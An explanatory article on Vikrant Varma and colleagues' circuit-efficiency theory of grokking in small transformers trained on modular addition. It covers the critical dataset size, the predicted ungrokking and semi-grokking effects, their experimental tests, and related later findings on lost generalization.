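# Vikrant Varma's predictions of ungrokking and semi-grokking in neural networks

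## The circuit-efficiency theory and the critical dataset size

In grokking, a neural network reaches perfect accuracy on its training set, the examples it learns from, while still failing on the test set, the examples researchers hold back to check whether the learning carries over. After far more training on the same data, its test accuracy rises too, sometimes to 100%. Researchers had usually expected a network to change little once its training error settled near zero.

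Researchers at OpenAI noticed the effect in 2021. In the standard illustration, from *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022), a small network had to fill in a table of division modulo 97 after seeing half of the entries. Its training accuracy was close to perfect within 1,000 optimization steps, but its test accuracy barely moved for the first 100,000 steps and took nearly a million to reach the same level. Power and colleagues also found that the time to generalize grows steeply as the training set shrinks. On one task, when the network saw 25 to 30% of the table, removing 1% of the data raised the median time to generalize by 40 to 50%. Of the training adjustments they tried, weight decay, a penalty that pushes a network's parameters towards zero, helped generalization most.

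In September 2023, *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, by Varma, Shah and three colleagues at Google DeepMind, described grokking as a contest between two mechanisms inside the network, one that memorizes answers and one that computes the rule. The two differ in how large the network's parameters must be to support them. Several other explanations of grokking already existed, but this one predicted two effects that nobody had looked for. A network that has grokked should lose its generalization if it is trained further on too little data (ungrokking), and training near a particular size of dataset, the critical dataset size, might produce generalization that arrives late and stays partial (semi-grokking). Both predictions depend on the critical dataset size, which in turn depends on a notion of efficiency.

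### The task and the two circuits

Most of the experiments use modular addition. Given two numbers a and b from 0 to 112, the network must output the remainder of a + b divided by 113. For 100 and 50 the answer is 37. There are 12,769 possible pairs, so researchers can train the network on some of them and test it on the rest. The network is a one-layer transformer, a very small version of the networks behind language models. It receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, with no information about order or size, and must learn the arithmetic from the examples.

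Modular addition is also convenient because researchers know how a network that has grokked it computes the answer. *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) analyzes a transformer trained on 30% of the pairs. The transformer fitted those pairs quickly and generalized after around 10,000 passes through them. It places the numbers on circles and adds them by rotation. Its score for each candidate answer c is close to a weighted sum of terms cos(ω(a + b − c)), taken over five "key frequencies" ω, all multiples of 2π/113. When c is the right answer, every cosine equals 1 and the sum peaks. When c is wrong, the cosines have different values and largely cancel.

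Varma and colleagues use the word "circuit" loosely for any internal mechanism that turns inputs into scores of this kind. The rotation mechanism is a generalizing circuit because it works on pairs the network has never seen. A memorizing circuit stores the training answers one by one. They did not know in detail how it does this, which matters later when they try to measure the circuit.

### Why the more efficient circuit wins

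The raw score that a network gives to each possible answer is a logit. To turn logits into probabilities, the network exponentiates them and divides by the total. Cross-entropy loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, is minus the logarithm of the probability on the correct answer, averaged over the training set. For a single example it comes to

cross-entropy = log(1 + Σ exp(wrong logit − correct logit)),

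where the sum runs over the 112 wrong answers. Suppose the correct logit is 5 and all the others are 0. The network answers correctly, and the loss is about 0.56. Double the logits and the loss drops to about 0.005, although the accuracy was perfect all along. Varma and colleagues prove the general version: once a network classifies every training example correctly, multiplying all its logits by any number above 1 lowers the cross-entropy. It never reaches zero, so gradient descent, the procedure that moves the parameters in whatever direction lowers the loss, keeps finding room for improvement in larger logits.

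Larger logits ordinarily take larger parameters, and here weight decay pushes the other way. Write P for the parameter norm, the square root of the sum of the squared parameters. The combined loss is then

total loss = cross-entropy + (α/2) × P²,

where α sets the strength of the weight decay. Training settles where the two pressures balance. (The formula idealizes the experiments a little. They used AdamW, an optimizer that shrinks every parameter by a small fraction at each step instead of adding a penalty to the loss, and Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, point out that the two are not equivalent for optimizers of this type. Both do push the norm down.)

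A network can contain two circuits that each give correct answers on the training set. A circuit is efficient if it needs little parameter norm to produce logits of a given size. Cross-entropy on the training set depends only on the circuits' combined logits. If the network has relied on the inefficient circuit, gradient descent can therefore strengthen the efficient one and weaken the other, reducing the penalty on parameter norm while keeping the cross-entropy the same. This can continue long after training accuracy reaches 100%. If the efficient circuit is the one that generalizes, test accuracy rises as a side effect.

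### Three ingredients and a simulation

In this theory, three conditions are enough to produce grokking: the network has a generalizing circuit as well as a memorizing one, the generalizing circuit is more efficient, and the network learns it more slowly. The slower learning explains the delay, since a network that learned the generalizing circuit immediately would generalize from the start.

Varma and colleagues tested this with a minimal simulation in which each circuit is a fixed lookup table. The generalizing table is right on both training and test inputs, while the memorizing table is right on the training inputs but confidently wrong on the test inputs. Gradient descent adjusts only how strongly each table counts towards the final logits. They made each strength the product of two factors to control the speed of learning. The gradient on one factor is proportional to the other, so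 a circuit with one tiny factor grows slowly at first. That factor started at 0.005 for the generalizing circuit and at 1 for the memorizing circuit. To produce equal logits, the generalizing circuit needed a norm of 1 and the memorizing circuit a norm of 2.

These settings produced the familiar grokking curves. Training loss fell early, but the generalizing circuit didn't grow appreciably until around step 2,500. It then displaced the memorizing circuit, and test loss fell late while the total norm shrank. Raising the generalizing circuit's norm from 1 to 4 made it less efficient than the memorizing circuit. It then never grew, and test loss stayed high. With the norm back at 1 but the same starting factors for both circuits, test loss fell together with training loss, so there was no grokking.

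The simulation shows that the ingredients are enough to produce grokking, but its builders set the slow learning by hand. It also treats the circuits as separate, interacting only through the sum of their logits. Varma called this "completely unrealistic" in a 2024 interview with Daniel Filan, host of the podcast AXRP, though he defended its predictions. He said that in real networks, much of the norm behind memorization and generalization comes from the same weights.

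Varma regarded it as an open question why generalizing circuits should be slow to learn, but he offered an idea from Adam Jermyn and Buck Shlegeris. A network can memorize each example independently, so each one it memorizes improves its training performance immediately. A generalizing circuit has several parts, and each is nearly useless until the others work.

It is easier to establish that the slowness is real. The transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied memorized its training data during the first 1,400 passes. The rotation mechanism then formed over the passes up to about 9,400, while test loss stayed flat. The memorized answers faded and test loss dropped only after that. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (Song and Ye, 2026) timed memorization and generalization separately in transformers of many sizes. Small models learned modular division faster than they could memorize an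 equivalent set of random answers, and they generalized without delay, even when they had ample capacity to memorize. Consistent grokking began at roughly the model size where memorization became faster, though there was a systematic offset between the two sizes.

### One more training example

According to Varma and colleagues, whether the generalizing circuit is the efficient one depends on the amount of training data.

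The argument compares two networks trained with weight decay, one on D examples and the other on the same D examples plus one more. On average, the second network cannot be more efficient than the first. If it were, it would also do better on the original D examples, with similar cross-entropy and a smaller norm, so training on those examples should have found it already. Efficiency can therefore stay level or fall as the dataset grows, but it should not rise.

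Which of these happens depends on whether the first network already gets the new example right. If it does, the example adds hardly any loss, and the same network works for both datasets. If it doesn't, the example adds a large loss, and reducing that loss requires a larger parameter norm.

A memorizing circuit nearly always gets a new pair wrong, because its stored answers carry no information about that pair and a guess among 113 possibilities is almost sure to be wrong. It therefore has to change with nearly every added example, and its efficiency declines. A generalizing circuit computes the answer to the 1,501st pair exactly as it computed the first 1,500, so it doesn't have to change and its efficiency stays the same.

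With very few examples, say fewer than five, memorizing is trivially easy, and Varma and colleagues hypothesize that it requires a smaller norm than computing the rule. If so, the norm needed for memorization rises with every example and must eventually overtake the norm needed for generalization. The number of examples at which the two are equal is the critical dataset size. They expect grokking well above this size, and they expect the network to keep memorizing well below it, because memorization then requires the smaller norm. On a task with few possible inputs, the examples may run out before the two norms become equal.

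Some invented numbers make the crossing concrete. Fix the size of the logits, and suppose the two circuits need the following parameter norms to produce them:

| Training examples | Memorizing circuit | Generalizing circuit |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,500 | 30 | 30 |
| 2,500 | 50 | 30 |

The critical dataset size here is 1,500 examples. At 2,500 examples, the squared norm is 2,500 for memorization and 900 for generalization, so weight decay favors generalization. At 500 examples, the squared norms are 100 and 900, so weight decay favors memorization.

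The table also shows why the strength of weight decay should not affect the crossing point. The penalty is α/2 times the squared norm, so doubling α doubles it for both circuits, and the circuit with the smaller penalty still has the smaller penalty. Varma and colleagues therefore predicted that the critical dataset size does not depend on the strength of the decay, provided there is some (grokking also occurs without any, which is a difficulty for the theory). Stronger decay should only change how long the transition takes. Because a network settles at smaller logits under stronger decay, the prediction also assumes that the lines cross at the same number of examples for small logits as for large ones. The theory's mathematical model guarantees this, because in it the norms of both circuits grow with their logits according to the same power law, but real circuits might not behave this way.

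Nanda and colleagues had set out the core of this reasoning before the 2023 paper. In an appendix of speculations, they wrote that the complexity of memorization grows with the training set while that of generalization is constant, and that "the two must cross at some point". They also recognized that the comparison must hold training loss fixed, since either solution can have large or small weights. Varma and colleagues present their theory as a specific version of this explanation. They replaced "complexity" with a measurable quantity, analyzed what happens around the crossing, and added experiments.

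### Measuring efficiency

The most direct of those experiments tests the two trends and requires networks that contain only one kind of circuit. For pure memorization, Varma and colleagues replaced the correct answers in the training data with random ones, which left no rule to find, and assumed that all of the network's norm goes into memorizing. For pure generalization, they trained on large datasets and checked that the rotation mechanism produced nearly all of the network's output. They took the logits for every answer to every pair, about 1.4 million numbers, and required more than 95% of their norm to lie in the "trigonometric subspace", which consists of combinations of the 56 cosine patterns that the mechanism can produce.

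They then varied the dataset size, the strength of weight decay and the random seed (which fixes the network's initial parameters), and recorded the norm and the correct logit at the end of each run. At a given logit, the memorizing networks needed a larger norm as the dataset grew, while the generalizing networks needed the same norm at every size. The memorizing networks also covered a much wider range of norms, and at the extreme they were more efficient than the generalizing ones, which must happen somewhere for the lines to cross.

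Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, later found similar evidence in simpler networks on modular addition and division. In all 14 runs with a real delay, the network's norm was lower when it generalized than when it had finished memorizing, with a median ratio of 0.42. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because weight decay would tend to shrink a network that has finished memorizing anyway, and the norm of the whole network doesn't show how much each circuit contributes.

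The random labels are the part of the 2023 test most open to doubt. In their favor, Power and colleagues remarked that the data is "effectively random" to a network that has merely memorized it. But an addition table has a symmetry that random answers lack. Because a + b equals b + a, one stored answer can serve for two pairs. Varma and colleagues acknowledge that networks can memorize with or without this shortcut and judge that the difference does not affect their analysis. When Huang, Hu and colleagues measured memorization in *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (2024), they preserved the symmetry by giving mirrored pairs the same random answer. Ignoring it should cause only modest distortion for small training sets, since only about 12% of examples in a set of 1,500 have their mirror image in the set. A harder problem is that a random-label network never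 contains a generalizing circuit. In ordinary grokking the two circuits share weights, which may change how efficiently the network memorizes each example.

The results also vary greatly between seeds. When all the generalizing networks are plotted together, those with larger norms don't visibly tend to have larger logits, which seems to contradict the theory. The tendency does appear among runs that share a seed and a dataset size and differ only in weight decay. Varma and colleagues suspect that different seeds produce versions of the same circuit that use different key frequencies, and that some versions are more efficient than others. Filan was surprised that such a simple task would allow this variation. Varma answered that networks differ in how many frequencies they use and how strongly, but said he was not really sure.

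If efficiency varies by random seed, so does the critical dataset size, which Varma and colleagues concede is "an oversimplified concept". It also varies with the network. Huang and colleagues found that a transformer with an internal width of 64 generalized almost perfectly from 3,000 examples of modular addition, while one with a width of 32 needed 4,000.

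## Ungrokking: how a network loses generalization on less data

A network that has grokked modular addition can stop generalizing if researchers remove most of its training examples and keep training it. When the examples are first removed, the network still answers all the remaining ones correctly, with cross-entropy close to zero, because its rotation mechanism works for any pair.

The circuit-efficiency theory predicts that a network will stop generalizing if its training set shrinks below the critical dataset size, because memorizing the examples then takes less parameter norm than generalizing. Memorizing would give the same cross-entropy with a smaller weight-decay penalty, so gradient descent should strengthen the memorizing circuit and shrink the generalizing one. Training accuracy stays perfect while test accuracy falls. Varma and colleagues called this ungrokking because it is grokking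 in reverse.

They also predicted that as the reduced dataset gets larger, final test accuracy should rise sharply from near-random to very strong around the critical size. Because the strength of weight decay doesn't change the critical size, it shouldn't affect final accuracy either.

The theory predicts a sharp change but not the dataset size at which it occurs. In his interview with Filan, Varma first said that the group could predict the exact size, but when pressed, he agreed that the theory does not provide it. Finding it requires measuring how much norm each circuit needs. A more demanding test would estimate this size from networks that only memorize and networks that only generalize, then check whether grokked networks lose the rule at the same size.

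### The experiments

Varma and colleagues trained their one-layer transformer on all 12,769 pairs until it converged. They then continued training it on a small random subset and measured its test accuracy at the end, repeating this for many subset sizes and several strengths of weight decay. Test accuracy rose sharply from near zero to a high level as the subset size increased. The curves of accuracy against subset size overlapped almost perfectly for the different strengths of weight decay.

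A closer look at the transition used seven subset sizes from 390 to 1,494 pairs, or about 3% to 12% of the table, with ten random seeds for each. Training accuracy remained perfect in these runs. On the smallest subsets test accuracy fell to a poor level, and on intermediate ones it settled in between. With 800 to 1,000 pairs, for example, some runs ended at about 70%. (A network trained from random initialization ended at a similar accuracy with about 2,000 pairs, so the critical size seems to depend on where training starts.)

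The group repeated the experiment on nine more tasks in modular arithmetic and permutation composition, with a second stage of training that lasted 100,000 steps. Test accuracy fell in many cases, often to nearly 0%. The transition point was independent of weight decay for most but not all tasks.

Some of the exceptions may have arisen because the runs stopped after 100,000 steps. According to the theory, weaker weight decay should not change the final test accuracy, but it should slow ungrokking because it shrinks the parameter norm less strongly. Varma told Filan he was fairly sure the group had seen this slowing, though they did not publish it. Test accuracy in networks with weak decay might therefore still have been falling when the runs ended. Longer runs would show whether the exceptions disappear.

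### What the falling accuracy measures

The first stage of training used every pair, including those that became "test" pairs in the second stage. The network's initial test accuracy of 100% was therefore training accuracy, and its accuracy later fell on examples it had already seen.

Accuracy probably did not fall mainly because the network had stored the removed answers and then forgot them, although this is possible. In the efficiency experiments, networks trained on large datasets produced more than 95% of their logit norm through the rotation mechanism. A network with a working rule would also answer the removed pairs correctly whatever else it forgot, so an accuracy near zero means the rule no longer determined the output. A cleaner experiment would let a network grok on, say, half of the pairs, shrink that half, and measure accuracy only on pairs it had never trained on.

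Varma and colleagues also found some more direct evidence that the balance between the circuits shifts. They split the logits of the ungrokked networks into a part that fits the rotation mechanism and a remainder, which they attributed to memorization. As the dataset grew, the ratio of the rotation part to the remainder on the correct answer's logit rose steadily, over six orders of magnitude. The split is crude because both circuits favor the correct answer on training pairs, so the rotation part probably includes some memorization. But this error seems unlikely to produce the whole trend.

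The transition is sharp only in the sense that most of the change happens within a few-fold range of dataset sizes. An appendix plot of the same 70 runs shows test accuracy changing smoothly with dataset size. In the theory's simplified model, accuracy would jump from 0 to 100% as soon as the generalizing circuit's logits exceeded the memorizing circuit's. In a real network, the generalizing circuit produces larger logits for some pairs than others, so it overtakes the memorizing circuit on a growing share of pairs as the dataset grows. Varma acknowledged in the interview that the simplified theory does not hold here.

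### The catastrophic-forgetting objection

Researchers have known since at least 1989 that a network learning new material can lose what it learned before, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. Reviewers of the 2023 paper asked how ungrokking differed from this. Varma and colleagues accept that ungrokking is a special case of catastrophic forgetting, but argue that their theory makes much more precise predictions about it.

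Varma and his coauthors' best point is that ungrokking requires only removing examples. Catastrophic forgetting typically involves new examples, which push the parameters in directions that damage the old skill. In ungrokking, the network gets no new examples, and its existing rule still fits all the remaining ones. According to the theory, the network loses that rule anyway because weight decay favors an alternative that fits the smaller dataset with smaller weights.

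They also point to the sharp transition, which is weaker support because the appendix plot is smooth, and to the independence from weight decay, which is stronger. The curves for different strengths of weight decay overlap, at least over the range of strengths tested. This counts against the idea that weight decay simply wears away whatever the network no longer uses on the current data, since stronger decay should then cause more forgetting.

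The theory explains less about forgetting in general. Filan asked whether it could explain elastic weight consolidation, a popular remedy that slows changes to the weights that mattered most for the old task. Varma said it could not directly. The remedy seems to assume that the old skill uses a largely separate set of weights, and the theory does not specify where in the network each circuit is.

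Filan also proposed an experiment to separate efficiency from weight decay. Researchers would find a case of grokking that doesn't depend on weight decay, continue training the network on subsets of the data of various sizes, and look for a critical size. Varma agreed that the theory predicts a critical size, as long as training still selects the circuit that is most efficient by some other measure. Finding one would be good evidence that the idea extends beyond parameter norm.

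### A boundary in weight decay?

A result from 2026 seems to contradict the claim about weight decay. When Kataria trained simple networks from scratch, nearly all grokked at a weight decay of 1.0 or above, but fewer than 60% did at 0.1. Kataria conjectures that memorization is stable below a critical strength near 1.0, and describes generalization below that strength as suppressed "regardless of training duration".

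Kataria, however, recorded whether a network first reached 95% test accuracy within 150,000 steps. The ungrokking experiments began with networks that already generalized, removed data, and measured their final accuracy. Kataria also used much more data, at least 30% of the possible pairs (about 3,800 for addition modulo 113), while the ungrokking sweep used at most 1,494. The circuit-efficiency theory predicts that, with 3,800 pairs, a network should eventually generalize at any positive strength of weight decay, and that weak decay should only delay this.

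The delay could account for much of the apparent boundary. In Kataria's fitted formula, the time to generalize is proportional to the weight decay raised to the power −0.64, so reducing the decay tenfold makes grokking take more than four times as long. Some runs would then reach the cap before they generalized. *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (2026) allowed more steps. Its networks learned modular addition and multiplication together, and they grokked at every non-zero weight decay tested, taking about 13,000 steps at 1.0 and about 98,000 at 0.1. Stopping every run at 30,000 steps would have produced an apparent boundary between 0.2 and 0.3. Without weight decay, the networks never grokked within the steps allowed.

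Too much weight decay can also prevent learning. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) reports on a network of about 12,000 parameters trained on addition modulo 10. It grokked in 20% of runs without weight decay and in 90% at a strength of 0.1, but never at 1.0, where Kataria's networks nearly always succeeded. The setup therefore affects both where such a boundary lies and which side of it networks succeed on. The ungrokking claim that final accuracy doesn't depend on weight decay can hold only while the decay is weak enough for the network to fit its training data.

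An experiment could contradict Varma and colleagues only by taking grokked networks, reducing their data to the same size, training them until nothing changed, and finding different final accuracies at different strengths of weight decay. The exceptions among the team's own additional tasks come closer to this than Kataria's boundary does.

### Natural ungrokking in language models

Networks can also lose a general rule when nobody removes any data. Li and Sreedhar (2026), in *Natural Ungrokking*, followed a language model with 11.5 million parameters as it trained on web text. The model learned to rate "she" as more likely than "he" after phrases with a girl's name, such as "Sue cried because", although "he" is more common in the text overall. Its accuracy on held-out phrases of this kind reached 0.94 by step 925 but fell to near zero by step 3,500. The model still chose correctly after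 boys' names, where the correct pronoun is also the more common one.

Li and Sreedhar attribute the loss to low support frequency, which is how often the rule prevails in the training text. For this rule, they counted how often "she" appears within 16 tokens (words or pieces of words) of a feminine cue. The rule survived in all nine runs on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories where such cases are common, and in none of the runs on web text. The amount of training data affected how far accuracy fell, but not whether the rule survived.

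The two collections differ in many other ways, so the better evidence comes from editing one of them. Li and Sreedhar changed "she" to "he" after girls' names in TinyStories and left everything else alone. The network lost the rule in all three runs when they changed every case, but not when they changed about 44%, which left the evidence roughly balanced. Average accuracy on a second rule, the choice between "a" and "an", fell steadily as they edited more of its cases, from 0.96 with none edited to 0.49 with two thirds edited and zero with all edited.

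The pronoun rule also rises and falls in the smaller models of Pythia, a public family of language models with checkpoints saved during training. Li and Sreedhar tested five sizes, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Smaller models tended to end training with a deeper collapse of the rule, and models with 410 million parameters or more showed no collapse.

The rule was much harder to restore than to destroy. Li and Sreedhar trained new models on web text with added documents that paired girls' names with "she", at up to three times the density in TinyStories. The rule did not survive in any valid run. When they placed all the added documents before the point where the collapse usually begins, one model reached perfect accuracy while the documents lasted, but lost the rule after they ended. The failure may be partly because the added documents used names that never appeared in the test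 phrases, so a model could have learned those particular names without learning a general rule about girls' names.

As in ungrokking, the network learns a rule that works on new examples, then loses it to a competing rule when the training data gives the first too little support. Neither account reliably predicts when this loss occurs. Li and Sreedhar preregistered a theory of the critical frequency, and both of its predictions about how the rules would rank failed.

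The mechanism is different, though. In natural ungrokking, the dataset never shrinks, and the rule loses to a common pattern in the text that gives wrong answers where the rule applies. In Varma's ungrokking, the memorizing circuit gives the right answer to every training example and wins because it is more efficient. More importantly, the web runs used no weight decay, so weight decay cannot have caused the collapse. The lack of weight decay was not enough to cause it either, since a model trained on TinyStories with the same optimizer settings kept the rule, with a final accuracy of 0.927. Natural ungrokking therefore shows that rules can disappear for lack of support in more realistic training, but it does not confirm the circuit-efficiency explanation.

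### Anti-grokking after very long training

Prakash and Martin (2025), in *Grokking and Generalization Collapse*, found another late loss of generalization, which they named anti-grokking. They trained a three-layer network on 1,000 images of handwritten digits for ten million steps, much longer than usual, without weight decay. Test accuracy peaked at around one million steps and later fell to about 50%, while training accuracy stayed perfect.

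Prakash and Martin (2026), in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, extended the finding to addition modulo 113, using a one-layer transformer with the same dimensions as the one in the ungrokking experiments. Its average test accuracy fell from 97% to 68%. They overstate both collapses by describing them as a return to chance accuracy, which is about 10% on the digits and less than 1% on modular addition.

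Anti-grokking looks much like ungrokking if you see only the accuracy curves, because in both the network generalizes and then gets worse on the test set while still making no mistakes on the training set. But in anti-grokking the training data never changes, and weight decay helps preserve generalization, whereas in the theory of ungrokking it drives the network back to memorization. Adding a small amount of weight decay (0.01) to the digit network replaced the collapse with a slight dip and a long plateau. *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory* (2026) also reports that weight decay makes the loss of test accuracy much smaller but doesn't eliminate overfitting. The published controls with weight decay cover only the digit network, so it is less clear what weight decay would do in modular addition.

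It is also uncertain whether memorization takes over in anti-grokking. In the digit network, some first-layer weights came to resemble particular digits, which Prakash and Martin interpret as memorized examples. But in the modular-addition run they examined most closely, the averaged logits still contained the key frequencies of the rotation mechanism after test accuracy had collapsed to 60%.

Prakash and Martin point out that the circuit-efficiency theory does not predict anti-grokking, because the theory assumes weight decay. Anti-grokking therefore falls outside the theory and doesn't count against it. It does raise the possibility that ungrokking came from the large amount of extra training in the second stage of those experiments. But extra training alone cannot explain why test accuracy collapsed only on the smaller subsets, because the networks that kept larger subsets also went through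 a second stage and their test accuracy stayed high.

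## Semi-grokking: partial generalization near the critical size

Ungrokking follows directly from the circuit-efficiency theory, but the theory doesn't determine what a network will do at the critical dataset size, where the two circuits need the same norm.

Varma and colleagues saw two possibilities near the critical size. Training might strengthen one circuit and suppress the other, so that a network either groks or never generalizes, perhaps depending on its random seed. Or training might keep a mixture of both, producing semi-grokking. The network would still memorize first, so its test accuracy would rise late, but only to a middling level. The group acknowledged that the theory does not strictly imply semi-grokking. Failing to find it would not have refuted the theory, so semi-grokking is weaker evidence for the theory than ungrokking is.

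Later work sometimes states the prediction more loosely. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) describes semi-grokking as the result of training below the critical size. But the theory predicts plain memorization well below that size.

### How two circuits share the logits

Varma and colleagues proved that a simple model of competing circuits allows both outcomes. In the model, each circuit i has a weight wᵢ that multiplies its logits, and Pᵢ is the parameter norm the circuit needs when wᵢ = 1. All the circuits give the same logits on the training set at that weight, so a smaller Pᵢ means a more efficient circuit.

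The last quantity, κ (kappa), describes how fast logits grow with parameters: multiplying all of a circuit's parameters by c multiplies its logits by c^κ. This is exactly true of a simple network with κ layers, ReLU activations (which replace negative values with zero) and no added constants. A circuit with weight wᵢ therefore needs a norm of wᵢ^(1/κ) × Pᵢ, and the loss becomes

total loss = cross-entropy + (α/2) × Σ wᵢ^(2/κ) × Pᵢ²,

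where α is again the strength of weight decay and the sum runs over the circuits.

Because the circuits agree on the training set, cross-entropy depends only on the sum of their weights. Training can move weight from one circuit to another without changing it, so the best division is the one with the smallest penalty. The answer depends on whether κ is above or below 2:

- If κ is 2 or more, adding weight to a circuit never gets more expensive as the circuit grows. The most efficient circuit takes all the weight.
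- If κ is below 2, each addition costs more than the last, and the first sliver costs almost nothing. Every circuit keeps some weight, in proportion to Pᵢ^(−2κ/(2−κ)).

A small increase in a circuit's weight raises the weight decay penalty by an amount proportional to wᵢ^(2/κ − 1) × Pᵢ². Setting this amount equal across circuits gives the formula and its exponent. The threshold is 2 because weight decay penalizes the square of the norm. In the AXRP (2024) interview, Filan compared the two cases to investing: diminishing returns favor spreading the money, and increasing returns favor putting it all into the best option.

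For example, suppose two circuits each have a norm of 1 and together must supply a weight of 10. With κ = 1.2, the sum in the penalty is about 46 if one circuit supplies all the weight and about 29 if each supplies half. With κ = 4, the sum is about 3.2 if one circuit supplies all the weight and about 4.5 if each supplies half.

When the circuits differ in efficiency, the result depends strongly on κ. The table gives the weight of the generalizing circuit relative to the memorizing one:

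| Norm of memorizing circuit ÷ norm of generalizing circuit | κ = 1.2 (exponent −3) | κ = 1.8 (exponent −18) | κ above 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 | one circuit takes all |
| 1.1 | 1.33 to 1 | 5.6 to 1 | generalizing takes all |
| 2 | 8 to 1 | about 262,000 to 1 | generalizing takes all |

The group's simulation of grokking used κ = 1.2 and norms of 1 and 2. At the optimum, the memorizing circuit still has an eighth of the generalizing circuit's weight. With κ closer to 2, a balanced mixture requires the two norms to be almost identical, so it should occur over a narrower range of dataset sizes.

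### What the theorem leaves out

As with ungrokking, intermediate accuracy arises because a real generalizing circuit is more confident on some pairs than on others. A mixture of circuits is not enough to produce it, since in the model a generalizing circuit with only 1.33 times the weight of the memorizing one gives 100% test accuracy. Varma told Filan that, because of this uneven confidence, a network may need to lose its memorizing circuit, which gives strong wrong answers to many unseen pairs, before it reaches 100%.

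It is also unclear what κ should be in a real network. If κ counts layers, as in the ReLU example, semi-grokking should not happen in these experiments. The rotation mechanism uses several weight matrices in succession, which suggests a κ well above 2.

The group initially expected the norms and logits of real circuits to follow a power law like the one in the model. Shah later said that basically every piece of evidence they gathered, including the efficiency measurements, "seemed to falsify" this. He said the mismatch might come from using random answers to measure memorization.

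Without the power law there is no κ to compare with 2, so we cannot use the theorem to predict the outcome. But its reasoning does not require an exact power law. Two equally efficient circuits should both contribute to the logits whenever doubling one circuit's logits would more than double its squared norm. Measuring whether this holds at the logits where networks settle would make semi-grokking a proper prediction.

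### Two hundred runs

Semi-grokking is hard to produce even if real circuits do favor a mixture. The time to generalize rises steeply as the dataset shrinks, and Varma and colleagues estimated that the critical size was well below the smallest dataset on which anyone had demonstrated grokking. The critical size also varies with the random seed, so researchers cannot match it precisely in any one run. Test accuracy changes sharply with the balance between the circuits, so a run with a dataset slightly above or below the critical size looks like ordinary grokking or memorization.

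The group therefore trained many networks, using ten random seeds at each of 20 dataset sizes evenly spaced from 1,500 to 2,050 pairs (12 to 16% of the addition table). These sizes are somewhat above their estimate of the typical critical size, but they hoped that a few seeds would by chance produce an unusually inefficient generalizing circuit or an unusually efficient memorizing one, making the two about equally efficient.

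At least 6 of the 200 runs clearly ended in semi-grokking. In one, test accuracy spiked several times before settling at 83%, and training loss kept fluctuating within a fixed range. The group did not explain either effect. The theory does not predict how many runs should succeed, so a rate of about 3% is not evidence for or against it.

Many other runs paused at middling accuracy, some for millions of epochs (passes through the training data), and then generalized fully. Varma and colleagues examined one such run, which they describe as cherry-picked, trained on 1,532 pairs. Its test accuracy rose to about 55% after eight million epochs and stayed there for another ten million. Then the parameter norm dropped suddenly and accuracy rose to 100%. Test loss rose again at around 32 million epochs, and they do not know why.

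Varma and his colleagues suspect that a network can learn several versions of the generalizing circuit and that the more efficient versions take longer to learn. The network would first learn a version only about as efficient as the memorizing circuit, and later a more efficient one that displaces it. The sudden drop in norm fits this account. One could test it directly by checking whether the network's key frequencies change when it leaves a plateau.

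On this view, many of the six or more "final" cases may also be pauses. The group guessed that with longer training, many of the semi-grokked networks would have grokked fully, and many that had not generalized at all would have done so at least partly. This weakens the result, because the prediction is about where a network ends up once training has converged. A plateau of ten million epochs is still informative, because weight decay acts at every step and one that long would be surprising if training always drove the network towards a single circuit.

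The plateaus might also have another cause, such as a version of the rule that works for only some pairs. One could check by splitting the logits into a rotation part and a remainder, as the group did for ungrokked networks, but that split is crude. In semi-grokked networks, the remainder assigned large negative logits to the correct answers for some training pairs, which would be strange for a circuit that memorizes those answers.

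Varma and his colleagues looked for semi-grokking only in modular addition because it was so hard to produce. They cite their ungrokking results on nine other tasks as some support for expecting semi-grokking in those tasks too. Those results are indirect evidence at best, because a network that starts with the rule may settle at a mixture that a network trained from scratch would never reach.

### The starting point changes the critical size

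A network trained from random initialization needed roughly 2,000 pairs to end at about 70% accuracy, while networks that had already grokked on the full table needed about 800 to 1,000.

One explanation is that training on the full table leads to a more efficient generalizing circuit. In the invented example from the first section, the norm needed for memorization was one fiftieth of the number of examples. A generalizing circuit with a norm of 40 would match that norm at 2,000 examples, and one with a norm of 20 would match it at 1,000.

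Varma and colleagues found that, in all the runs they compared, networks that started from the grokked solution ended with a lower training loss than networks that started from random parameters. The randomly initialized networks had therefore not found the best solution. Lack of time may explain part of the gap, since some of them might have found it eventually.

This is one reason the group called the critical size an oversimplified concept. The argument for a single crossing point is based on the best memorizing circuit and the best generalizing circuit, but the outcome in a real network depends on the circuits that training has found. Final accuracy changed smoothly with dataset size in the ungrokking runs but not in the semi-grokking runs.

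Even the seed and the dataset may not determine the outcome. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* compared pairs of runs that were identical except for the number of processor threads, which changes the order in which the computer adds numbers and hence the rounding errors. In 49 of 300 pairs, only one run grokked, though the overall rate of grokking showed no detectable change. Larger networks may be less sensitive to these differences.

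### Do larger networks need less data?

Huang and colleagues reproduced semi-grokking on the same addition task and found that the critical size falls as networks get wider. They trained one-layer transformers of seven widths, from 32 to 64, on 2,000 to 4,000 pairs, with 11 seeds for each combination. At every width, average test accuracy rose to near-perfect as the training set grew by about 1,000 pairs, an interval they identify as the semi-grokking range. At width 64, this range was 2,000 to 3,000 pairs. The transformer in the 2023 experiments had a width of 128 and semi-grokked on 1,500 to 2,050 pairs, which fits the trend.

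(Huang and colleagues use two terms differently from Varma's group. They place the critical size at the top of the band, where accuracy becomes nearly perfect, although a point of equal efficiency should lie inside it. They also apply "ungrokking" to networks trained from scratch that never generalize, so their experiments do not test whether a grokked network loses the rule.)

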